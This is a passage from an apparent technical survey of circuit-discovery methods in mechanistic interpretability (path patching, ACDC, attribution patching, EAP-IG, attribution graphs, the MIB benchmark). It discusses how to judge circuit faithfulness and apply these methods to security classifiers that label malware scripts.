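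The number follows from the additive stream. Before layer $l$, counting from zero, the stream contains $1 + 13l$ terms: the embedding and 13 outputs from each earlier layer. Each of the 12 heads can use any of these terms in its query, key or value, which makes 36 inputs per layer. The MLP layer also reads from the 12 heads of its own layer, and the readout uses all 157 terms:

$$\sum_{l=0}^{11}\big[36(1+13l) + (13+13l)\big] + 157 = 32{,}491.$$

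The same count for Llama-3.1-8B gives about 1.6 million, if every head's keys and values count separately.

A circuit is then a subset of edges. To test it, a researcher runs the model on the clean input but sends corrupted values along every edge outside the circuit. If $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted input, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest, node $v$ receives

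$$\sum_u \big[i_{uv}\,z_u + (1-i_{uv})\,z'_u\big].$$

One later component can therefore receive a head's clean output while another receives its corrupted output, which is impossible when the whole head is patched. Hanna and colleagues measure faithfulness by normalising the circuit's score in the same way as a patching effect, so a circuit that fully reproduces the model's score has a faithfulness of 1.

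### Path patching

Suppose the downloaded file is a program, and head A copies that information to the final position. This raises the margin directly and also changes what head B, a few layers later, attends to. Replacing A's output with its value from the matched benign script lowers the margin by 2.0, but this drop combines A's direct effect with its effect through B.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate them. For the path from A to B's query, it works as follows:

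1. Run the model on both scripts and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the malicious script again. Overwrite A's output with the benign value, and hold every other head at its saved malicious output.
3. Save the query that B computes from the stream in this run. No other head has reacted to the change in A, so no other head can have passed it on.
4. Run the malicious script a last time. Overwrite only B's query with the saved one, and let everything after it respond normally.

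The drop in the margin in step 4 is A's effect through B's query. To measure A's direct effect, the researcher stops after step 2 and reads the margin there. In this example, the drop might be 1.5 through B and 0.5 directly. In a real model, the separate effects may not add up to the total, because the components interact.

Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute in step 2, so their "direct" effect includes effects that pass through the MLP layers. A researcher who treats MLP layers as nodes has to hold them fixed as well.

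### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues applied path patching to sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 Small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupted sentences used three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

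The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, and both numbers start from zero.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Mainly reads from | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the repeat and where the first "John" is |
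| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Provides the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Lowers the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Partly replaces ablated name movers |

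The table lists the heads in the order the model uses them, but Wang and colleagues discovered them in reverse. They first patched the path from each head to the logits. Three heads in the last layers pushed the output strongly towards the right name, and two pushed it strongly away. The first three put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that these three copy names in general, Wang and colleagues applied each head's output-value matrices to the residual stream at a name and looked at which words this promoted. The name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

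The next question was why these heads attend to "Mary" and not "John". Patching the paths into their queries identified the four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, "John"). Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching the paths into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads.

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid or which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing these heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. Using different names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the positions of the first two names lowered it to −0.99, which means "John" now had the higher logit. Position therefore mattered more than the name. When both signals were reversed, the logit difference was −3.16.

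This explanation suggested that repeating the right name as well could cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The correct answer was still "Mary", but the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of "John" instead produced only 0.4% errors, so the added length did not explain the failures. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. Still, a security team would want to use a circuit in a malware detector to predict which rewrites will cause errors.

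The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference when Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with averages, but it was still incomplete. They searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found some that left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart. The circuit also includes the MLP layers without explaining their role. GPT-2 Small could still do the task when any one MLP layer after the first was removed, but not when all of those later layers were removed together.

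### Pruning the graph automatically

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which paths to test. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC, described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it removes each incoming edge in turn by sending the corrupted value along it, then measures the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the remaining graph. If removing the edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC leaves it out permanently. Otherwise, it restores the edge.

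Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. Removing one edge raises the divergence to 0.12, so ACDC drops that edge. Removing the next edge raises it from 0.12 to 0.30, so ACDC keeps that one. A higher threshold gives a smaller but less faithful circuit.

One test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five component types in the known circuit.

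ACDC was less reliable on other tasks, and its results depended heavily on the metric and the corrupted inputs. On the name task, it found the negative name movers only with very small thresholds, and not at all when it measured logit difference instead of KL divergence. The order in which ACDC tests edges can also matter, and Conmy and colleagues saw one case in which it changed the results. If either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, as in the OR case, ACDC drops the one it tests first and keeps the other. ACDC is also slow, because it needs a separate run for every edge it tests.

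### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates all the effects at once. It uses the gradient, which gives the slope of the margin with respect to each internal value. For the edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimated change in the margin is

$$\Delta m_{u\to v} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v m,$$

where $\nabla_v m$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$ in the clean run. The formula multiplies how far the value would move by how steeply the margin changes at the starting point. One run on each input and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients, are enough for every edge in the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, report that this simple method beat ACDC and the other automated methods of the time.

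The estimate would be exact if the margin changed linearly as the value moved from clean to corrupted. Suppose a head sends a signal of 3 for the download script and 0 for its benign match, and each unit of signal adds 2 to the margin, up to a maximum of 4. Corrupting the signal lowers the margin by 4. But at a signal of 3 the margin has already levelled off, so the slope is zero and attribution patching estimates the edge's effect as zero.

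Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG, short for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. If $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, the estimate becomes

$$\Delta m_{u\to v} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_v m\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x - x')\Big).$$

If the signal in the example changes linearly with the blend, then with $K = 5$, the number Hanna and colleagues used, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slopes there are 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, which average 1.2, so the estimated change is −3 × 1.2 = −3.6, close to the true value of −4.

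They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. On subject-verb agreement, attribution patching produced useless circuits until they included 1,000 edges, partly because it, unlike the other methods, failed to give a high score to the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer. EAP-IG avoided this problem, and its circuits were at least as faithful as attribution patching's on every task. But on the name task, circuits from both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when scored by logit difference, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

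### Correcting the estimate

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components, and proposed a fix for each. Zhang and Wang (June 2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argued that such fixes are incomplete because they account only for local curvature (how sharply the slope changes at the patched component), while most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

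Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series. If patching changes a component's output by $\delta$,

$$\Delta m \approx \nabla m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. The full matrix would be enormous, but one extra backward pass gives the product $H\delta$, which is all the formula needs. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split $\delta$ into several steps and correct each one. This would matter in the levelled-off example, where the curvature at the starting point is zero as well, so a single correction would add nothing.

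They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Single correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
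| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The correction worked very well on the name task in Llama but removed almost none of the error in factual recall. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. A team therefore can't assume that corrected scores for a malware detector are accurate, especially since nobody knows in advance whether its verdicts behave more like the name task or factual recall.

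Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction relative to the original estimate as a warning sign. In Pythia-410M, their recommended cut-off caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were right. In GPT-2 Small, the warning sign correctly flagged head 4.11, a previous-token head in the name circuit. Attribution patching had ranked this head 27th, although its true effect was the seventh largest, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

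A team that runs exact patching only on the top-ranked components would miss heads like this one, so it should also test any flagged components. Zhang and Wang mention a follow-up method, Guided-AP, that uses a few exact patching results to learn the systematic errors in the remaining estimates.

### Attribution graphs

The nodes of a circuit can also be learned features. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to several later ones. They then drew an attribution graph of how these features affect each other and the output on a single prompt.

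The *circuit-tracer* library makes such graphs. Its PyPI page lists the nodes as active features, input tokens, output logits and error nodes. The error nodes represent the part of the MLP outputs that the transcoder does not reproduce. Each edge represents the direct effect of one node on another.

These effects are easy to calculate because the method holds the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values from the actual run, as rakaar, in *Paper of the Day*, explains in notes on the paper. With both fixed, everything between two features is linear. If feature $s$ has activation $f_s$ and writes the vector $v_s$, and feature $t$ responds to the pattern $k_t$, the edge between them is

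$$f_s\,(k_t \cdot J v_s),$$

where $J$ is the combined effect of the fixed attention and normalisation on the way. The edges into a feature, together with a constant, add up to its input before the activation function.

An attribution graph that holds attention fixed leaves out an important part of many mechanisms. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name mover heads attend. A graph for that sentence could show "Mary" passing to the output, but not why the model copied "Mary" instead of "John". For the download script, a graph might likewise trace evidence from `.exe` to the verdict without explaining why a head attended to `.exe`.

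In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended the graphs to cover this step. The attention score multiplies two stream vectors, so writing each vector as a sum of features splits the score into one term for each pair of features. A large term might pair a "this name is a repeat" feature at one position with a "John" feature at another.

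Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the original method available for popular open-weight models. It describes the graphs as only partly revealing a model's steps. An engineer still has to confirm the graph on the original model, as with other learned features.

### Comparing the methods on MIB

Hanna and colleagues found it misleading to judge a new search method by whether its circuits share components with known ones. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" should continue with "gems") had a node overlap of 0.58 with the circuit for matching capitals to countries. The category circuit reached a relative faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

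The circuit track of the MIB benchmark scores behaviour instead. Mueller and colleagues used the name task, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions with the answer in the prompt, and easy and hard school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmark measures faithfulness $f$ for circuits containing a growing proportion $k$ of the edges, starting from 0.1%, and summarises the curve in two ways:

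$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out components like the negative name movers can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. The circuit-model distance (CMD) increases with any difference from the full model, so 0 is best. CMD is more useful to a security team that wants to explain a detector's verdicts, including its mistakes.

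*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on MIB, in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods. The strongest on CPR was a hybrid ensemble from *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It averages the edge scores from attribution patching, two versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning, a slower method that uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Arad and colleagues singled out a method by Nikankin and colleagues for its CMD scores. This method recalculates the edge scores on resampled data and drops edges whose scores keep changing sign. The table gives CMD followed by CPR on the private test set.

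| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.73 | 0.05 / 1.15 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

The EAP-IG figures come from Mondorf and colleagues. Arad and colleagues list slightly worse ones, which match the public test set and make the new methods look better. With the private figures, neither new method clearly beats EAP-IG on CMD, and the only clear gain is the ensemble's on CPR. Mondorf and colleagues tested the ensemble on only these three combinations, with models far smaller than the detectors in Fetterman's study.

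Llama-3.1-8B is a closer match for those detectors, and the simplest method, attribution patching, performed well on it. On multiple-choice questions, Arad and colleagues report a CMD of 0.09 for attribution patching, 0.14 for EAP-IG and 0.45 for the method by Nikankin and colleagues. Attribution patching also did better than EAP-IG on the hard science questions, with a CMD of 0.18 compared with 0.22.

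EAP-IG remains the usual starting point in work from 2026. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train a single program to prune GPT-2 Small's graph for twelve behaviours. Without further training, the program also found fairly faithful circuits for seven new behaviours. It started from 3,000 edges picked with EAP-IG, and running a separate search for each behaviour still produced smaller circuits with less computation.

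*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) collects thirteen search methods in one library and recommends EAP-IG as the default. Most of the methods need a corrupted version of every input, but IBCircuit and CD-T need only clean inputs. A security team could therefore apply these two to malicious scripts even when it has no close benign match for them.

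## What a circuit result does and does not establish

A search method returns a list of components and connections. A researcher who calls that list the mechanism behind a behaviour is relying on five premises, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.
2. It leaves out nothing that the model uses and includes nothing superfluous.
3. No other circuit would do as well.
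4. It also describes the model on inputs outside the test set.
5. Knowing where the computation happens allows an engineer to correct it.

### Does the circuit reproduce the behaviour?

The usual test of this premise is faithfulness. For the name task in GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues measured it as the percentage of the logit difference that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated:

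$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average } m_{\text{circuit}}}{\text{average } m_{\text{model}}}.$$

The score can exceed 100%, and a negative score means that the circuit favours the wrong answer.

The score depends on which margin counts as 0%. Suppose the download script has a margin of 4 in the full model and 3 in the circuit, and its benign match has a margin of −3. The formula above measures from a margin of zero and gives 3 / 4, or 75%. The version that Hanna and colleagues use measures from the corrupted margin, here −3, and gives (3 + 3) / (4 + 3), or 86%.

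The choice of ablation makes a larger difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They also retested the name circuit, which originally scored 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they also accounted for token positions, the median was well over 100%, even though this version best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. Using values from single corrupted prompts instead of averages lowered the score, as did ablating heads at every position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%.

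Even the order of averaging affects how much of the model's behaviour a circuit appears to recover. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 2 and 1.5. Averaging the differences first gives 1.75 / 2.25, or 78%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 300%, which average 175%. On the real task, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A good average therefore wouldn't be enough to explain why a detector blocked one particular script.

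Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, not that faithfulness is meaningless. They demonstrate this in a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so its correct circuit is known. One connection carries information about tokens and their positions to an attention head that uses only the positions. Positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation leaves them intact and the connection looks unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes them, which makes the connection essential. Three search methods based on resample ablation appeared to make mistakes when graded against the zero-ablation circuit, but scored perfectly against the resample-ablation circuit.

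For a prompted malware classifier, zero ablation would test for a circuit that includes the components that make the model answer with a label at all. Patching in activations from the matched benign script leaves those components intact and isolates the ones that distinguish the malicious script from the benign one. Both circuits are reasonable to study, but their faithfulness scores aren't comparable.

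### Is anything missing or superfluous?

A perfectly faithful circuit can still leave out part of the mechanism. In the OR case, either the download command (component A) or the program file (component B) is enough to add 4 to the margin, so a circuit with A but not B reproduces the full 4. But removing A from both reduces the circuit's margin to 0 and leaves the model's at 4, because the model still has B.

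Completeness rules this out. If $F$ is the average margin, $C$ the circuit and $M$ the whole model, it requires

$$F(C \setminus K) \approx F(M \setminus K) \quad \text{for every subset } K \text{ of } C.$$

The name circuit failed this test, with gaps of up to 3.09. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so researchers can search for failures but can't practically rule them out. An incomplete circuit can lead to wrong predictions about which attacks will work. A security team that knew only about A would expect an attacker to escape detection by disguising the download command, but B would still catch the script.

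*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) turns such requirements into three statistical tests. Mechanism preservation requires the circuit to perform as well as the full model. Mechanism localization requires that the model can no longer do the task when the circuit is removed. Minimality requires the circuit to have no redundant connections. The circuit with A but not B would pass the preservation test and fail the localization test.

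Among the circuits found in trained models, the induction circuit passed two of the three strict tests, and a circuit for completing Python docstrings passed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues also provide more flexible tests that measure how close a circuit comes to the ideal, which is reasonable because a circuit that fails a strict test may still be a useful approximation.

Minimality itself has several meanings. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, using a network with two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its six components compute

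$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six with XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always $x_2$.

| Type of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | $v_1$ to $v_5$ |
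| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

A test that removes one component at a time finds every component of the circuit of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ necessary, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does no harm. Two attention heads that cancel each other could likewise look essential. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass through the components, the basic approach behind ACDC, guarantees subset-minimality if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Without that condition, they guarantee only that the search passes through a quasi-minimal circuit. Real models may well violate the condition, because some heads make the right answer less likely.

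### Could a different circuit do as well?

In the XOR network, the circuit containing only $v_1$ and the circuit of $v_2$ and $v_4$ share no components, yet both give the right output for every input. No input-output test could therefore show which of them is "the" mechanism.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in networks that had learned simple Boolean functions and were small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Many circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't help, because several algorithms matched the network's internal causal structure, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

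In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (June 2026) found similar results in language models. They used a copying task in which the model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the same five words again, and has to predict the target. They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They then ran ACDC on three independent samples per condition in five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits.

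Most of the variation between circuits in Pythia-1.4B came from the search itself, so a difference between the circuits for rare and common words does not establish that the model processes those words differently. Two circuits from different frequency bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band. Circuits from one sample were also about as accurate on other samples from the same band, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02.

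Makou and colleagues then sorted the connections by how many of the five conditions they appeared in. Those found in at least three conditions retained at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Connections found in only one condition were not specialised for it. Adding them to the connections common to all five improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition where they were found.

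But the circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits from the two higher-frequency bands were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words contained more connections. A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found that different circuits transferred well between conditions, but the difference in accuracy was mostly in the opposite direction.

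A looser evaluation would have hidden much of this. Suppose a circuit includes a head because of its connection to one later head. A strict evaluation keeps only that connection, whereas a looser one keeps all of the first head's outgoing connections, including those the search rejected. For the connections common to all five conditions, the looser evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A published faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which evaluation produced it.

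To check that its tests could detect a real difference, the study trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on the first token. In the six models that verifiably used different components for the two rules, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, although it doesn't show that the tests would detect every difference in a large pretrained model. The study also didn't test whether the circuits used different token positions or features.

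There are two good replies to the non-uniqueness objection. First, the important parts recur. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the characteristic attention pattern of induction heads belonged to the core common to all five conditions. The explanation that previous-token heads help induction heads find what to copy therefore still holds, even though the exact list of connections is not unique. Second, an explanation doesn't have to list connections. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1990s described recurrent networks as finite-state automata, which move between a limited number of states as they read the input.

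The other reply is pragmatic. Méloux and colleagues note that if an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or let people control it, several explanations can be equally acceptable. That may be enough for a security team, but it limits what the team can conclude. For example, if ACDC finds different circuits for scripts that download files and scripts that steal passwords, the team can't infer that the detector has two mechanisms. It should first test each circuit on the other type of script. Makou and colleagues also recommend running the search at least three times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

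### Does the circuit hold on other inputs?

The name circuit has problems even on sentences much like those used to find it. Miller and colleagues found that it was consistently less faithful when the gift recipient's name came first than when it came second. Makou and colleagues cite two further studies. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso showed that the circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs. In 2026, Franco and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fell into families depending on the sentence template. A name mover head could play the same general role in two families but carry different internal signals.

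*EXP-CAM* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Nainani and colleagues, which found that networks often reuse a shared set of components across varied inputs and adapt the connections between them. This suggests that components often keep their roles when their connections change. But that wouldn't be enough to predict a classifier's verdict on a rewritten script, because the changed connections could be what lets the rewrite evade the classifier.

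Two methods from 2026 offer mathematical guarantees, though of different things. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that a component's place in the circuit doesn't depend on a few of the examples. Their procedure works with any search method:

1. Delete each example at random with probability $p$, and find a circuit from the rest.
2. Repeat this many times. They used 1,000 random deletions.
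3. Include a component if its estimated chance of selection is reliably above a threshold $\tau$, such as 95%. Exclude it if its chance of being left out is reliably above $\tau$. Otherwise, mark it as undecided and leave it out of the final circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, the decision about any component that isn't undecided stays the same after up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

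additions, deletions or substitutions in the example set. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, their default for image models, $r$ is only 1. Tolerating 59 changes at the same threshold requires deleting 99% of the examples in each run, so it needs a large example set.

The language circuits were tested only in GPT-2 Small. On the standard name task, the certified circuit needed 58% fewer connections than an ordinary EAP-IG circuit to reach the same accuracy. On a harder version with unfamiliar prompts, it was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary circuit.

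But the full model was only 79% accurate on those prompts, so the certified circuit did not reproduce all of the model's mistakes. The gap was much larger for ResNet-101, an image classifier, which was 7% accurate on one set of difficult photographs while its certified circuits were 94% accurate. Each circuit was built for one class and tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that always answered with that class would have scored 100%. High accuracy on new inputs is therefore not evidence of faithfulness, and the guarantee doesn't cover faithfulness either. A security team trying to understand why its detector misses certain malware needs a circuit that also misses that malware.

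Hadad and colleagues guarantee faithfulness, but only close to chosen inputs. They join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance throughout a small region around each input. They can also prove that the circuit stays faithful over a continuous range of replacement values for the ablated components, which partly addresses the objection about the choice of ablation.

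The tests used small image networks of the kind found in verification competitions, for tasks such as recognising digits and traffic signs. Circuits found by ordinary sampling met the input guarantee in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits always met it and were only slightly larger, but they took longer to find, at about 50 minutes each on the CIFAR-10 image dataset instead of a fraction of a second.

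Verification software can't yet handle models anywhere near the size of Llama-3.1-8B. Even if it could, a guarantee that covers only the region around an input would be a poor fit for scripts. Replacing a PowerShell command with its alias changes whole tokens, and the new embeddings could lie far outside that region. The guarantee is more useful for images, because slightly changing the pixels of a photograph gives another realistic photograph, so the region contains many inputs of interest.

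### Does knowing the location allow repair?

The place where a model computes a behaviour is not always the best place to correct it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues) found that for stored facts it often isn't, although this varies between models. One reason this can happen is that a later layer can overwrite what an earlier one wrote, so an edit can work in a layer that never stored the fact.

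*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether information inside a model could be used to correct its errors. The task was medical triage on 400 patient messages and notes, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, flagged only 65 of the hazards. Yet a linear probe on its residual stream separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that a randomly chosen hazard had a 98.2% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless case.

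Steering was the most successful correction method. Basu and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 23 over the hazards the model had caught, subtracted the average over those it had missed, and added the resulting direction while the model wrote its answer. At the standard strength, this fixed 5 of the 79 missed hazards and broke 5 of the 65 correct detections, about the same as a random direction. At ten times that strength, it fixed 19 and broke 4.

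Another method used a sparse autoencoder, which found 3,695 features associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to their average values from correctly detected hazards changed no verdicts. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. However, they trained the autoencoder on only about 63,000 tokens, and an average of 1,455 features were active at each token, which is far from sparse. The failure may therefore reflect flaws in this autoencoder more than flaws in the approach.

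The study also overstates the gap between what the model represents and what it does. Basu and colleagues put the gap at 53 points by subtracting the 45% detection rate from the probe's AUROC, but these are different measures. The detection rate came from a keyword search of the model's answers, and it rose to 73% with a better search. The reported correction rates cover only the hazards, so they don't show whether stronger steering caused more false alarms.

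A bigger problem for the case against circuits is that none of the four methods in the study edited one. Steering adds the same direction to the residual stream for every input, which is much cruder than changing the components responsible for a particular mistake. More targeted changes can work, as the single-neuron change did in the Dallas example. But that experiment deliberately changed a correct answer, which is easier than fixing errors without breaking anything else.

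Basu and colleagues suggest two alternatives to steering. One is to retrain the model's weights, perhaps using directions found by probes. The other is to leave the model unchanged and use the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. A security team could add such a monitor to a malware detector that misses malicious scripts even though its residual stream distinguishes them from benign ones. The team would still have to test the monitor on rewritten scripts, because an attacker who can fool the detector may be able to fool the probe too.

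## What changes when the model is a security classifier

Most of the circuits described so far come from models that complete a sentence with a word. Security classifiers differ in four ways that matter for ablation and patching. Their readout can be more complicated, their inputs have no obvious counterpart in the other class, one of their two answers may be a default, and researchers test them on data that doesn't look much like real traffic.

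### Label words and classification layers

For a prompted decoder, direct logit attribution works as it does for names, but the result applies only to the exact label tokens measured. "malicious", "Malicious" and "A" have different rows in the unembedding matrix, so a component can raise the margin for one pair of labels and barely affect the margin for another. A researcher should therefore use the labels from the deployed prompt.

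An encoder with a single linear classification layer is just as simple. If $w$ and $b$ are that layer's weights and constants, the margin is

$$m = (w_{\text{mal}} - w_{\text{ben}})\cdot x_{\text{CLS}} + (b_{\text{mal}} - b_{\text{ben}}).$$

The last term shifts every verdict by the same amount and belongs to no component.

BERT's standard readout has two layers with a nonlinearity between them:

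$$z = W_{\text{cls}}\tanh(W_{\text{pool}}\,x_{\text{CLS}} + b_{\text{pool}}) + b_{\text{cls}}.$$

The tanh function squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, so the effects of separate components on the margin no longer sum to their combined effect. Suppose two heads each add 1.5 to one entry before the tanh, and the classification layer multiplies the result by 4. Together they add 4 × tanh(3) = 3.98 to the margin. Removing one head leaves 4 × tanh(1.5) = 3.62, a loss of 0.36, while removing both removes all 3.98.

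*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) splits the credit by replacing the curve with a straight line through zero and the actual value. In the example, each head gets 1.99. These credits add up correctly, but they don't predict what happens when one head is missing. DecompX assigns credit to input tokens, although the same step would work for components. Leaving the classification layers out of the method made its explanations worse than leaving out the MLP layers did. Part of that damage may come from the change in scoring, because without the classification layers the method scored each token by the length of a vector, which can't show which class the token supports.

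A team can find a component's exact direct effect by removing its contribution and rerunning only this last step, as with Llama's final normalisation. But for many encoders, that contribution is itself hard to work out.

### Encoders that normalise after each addition

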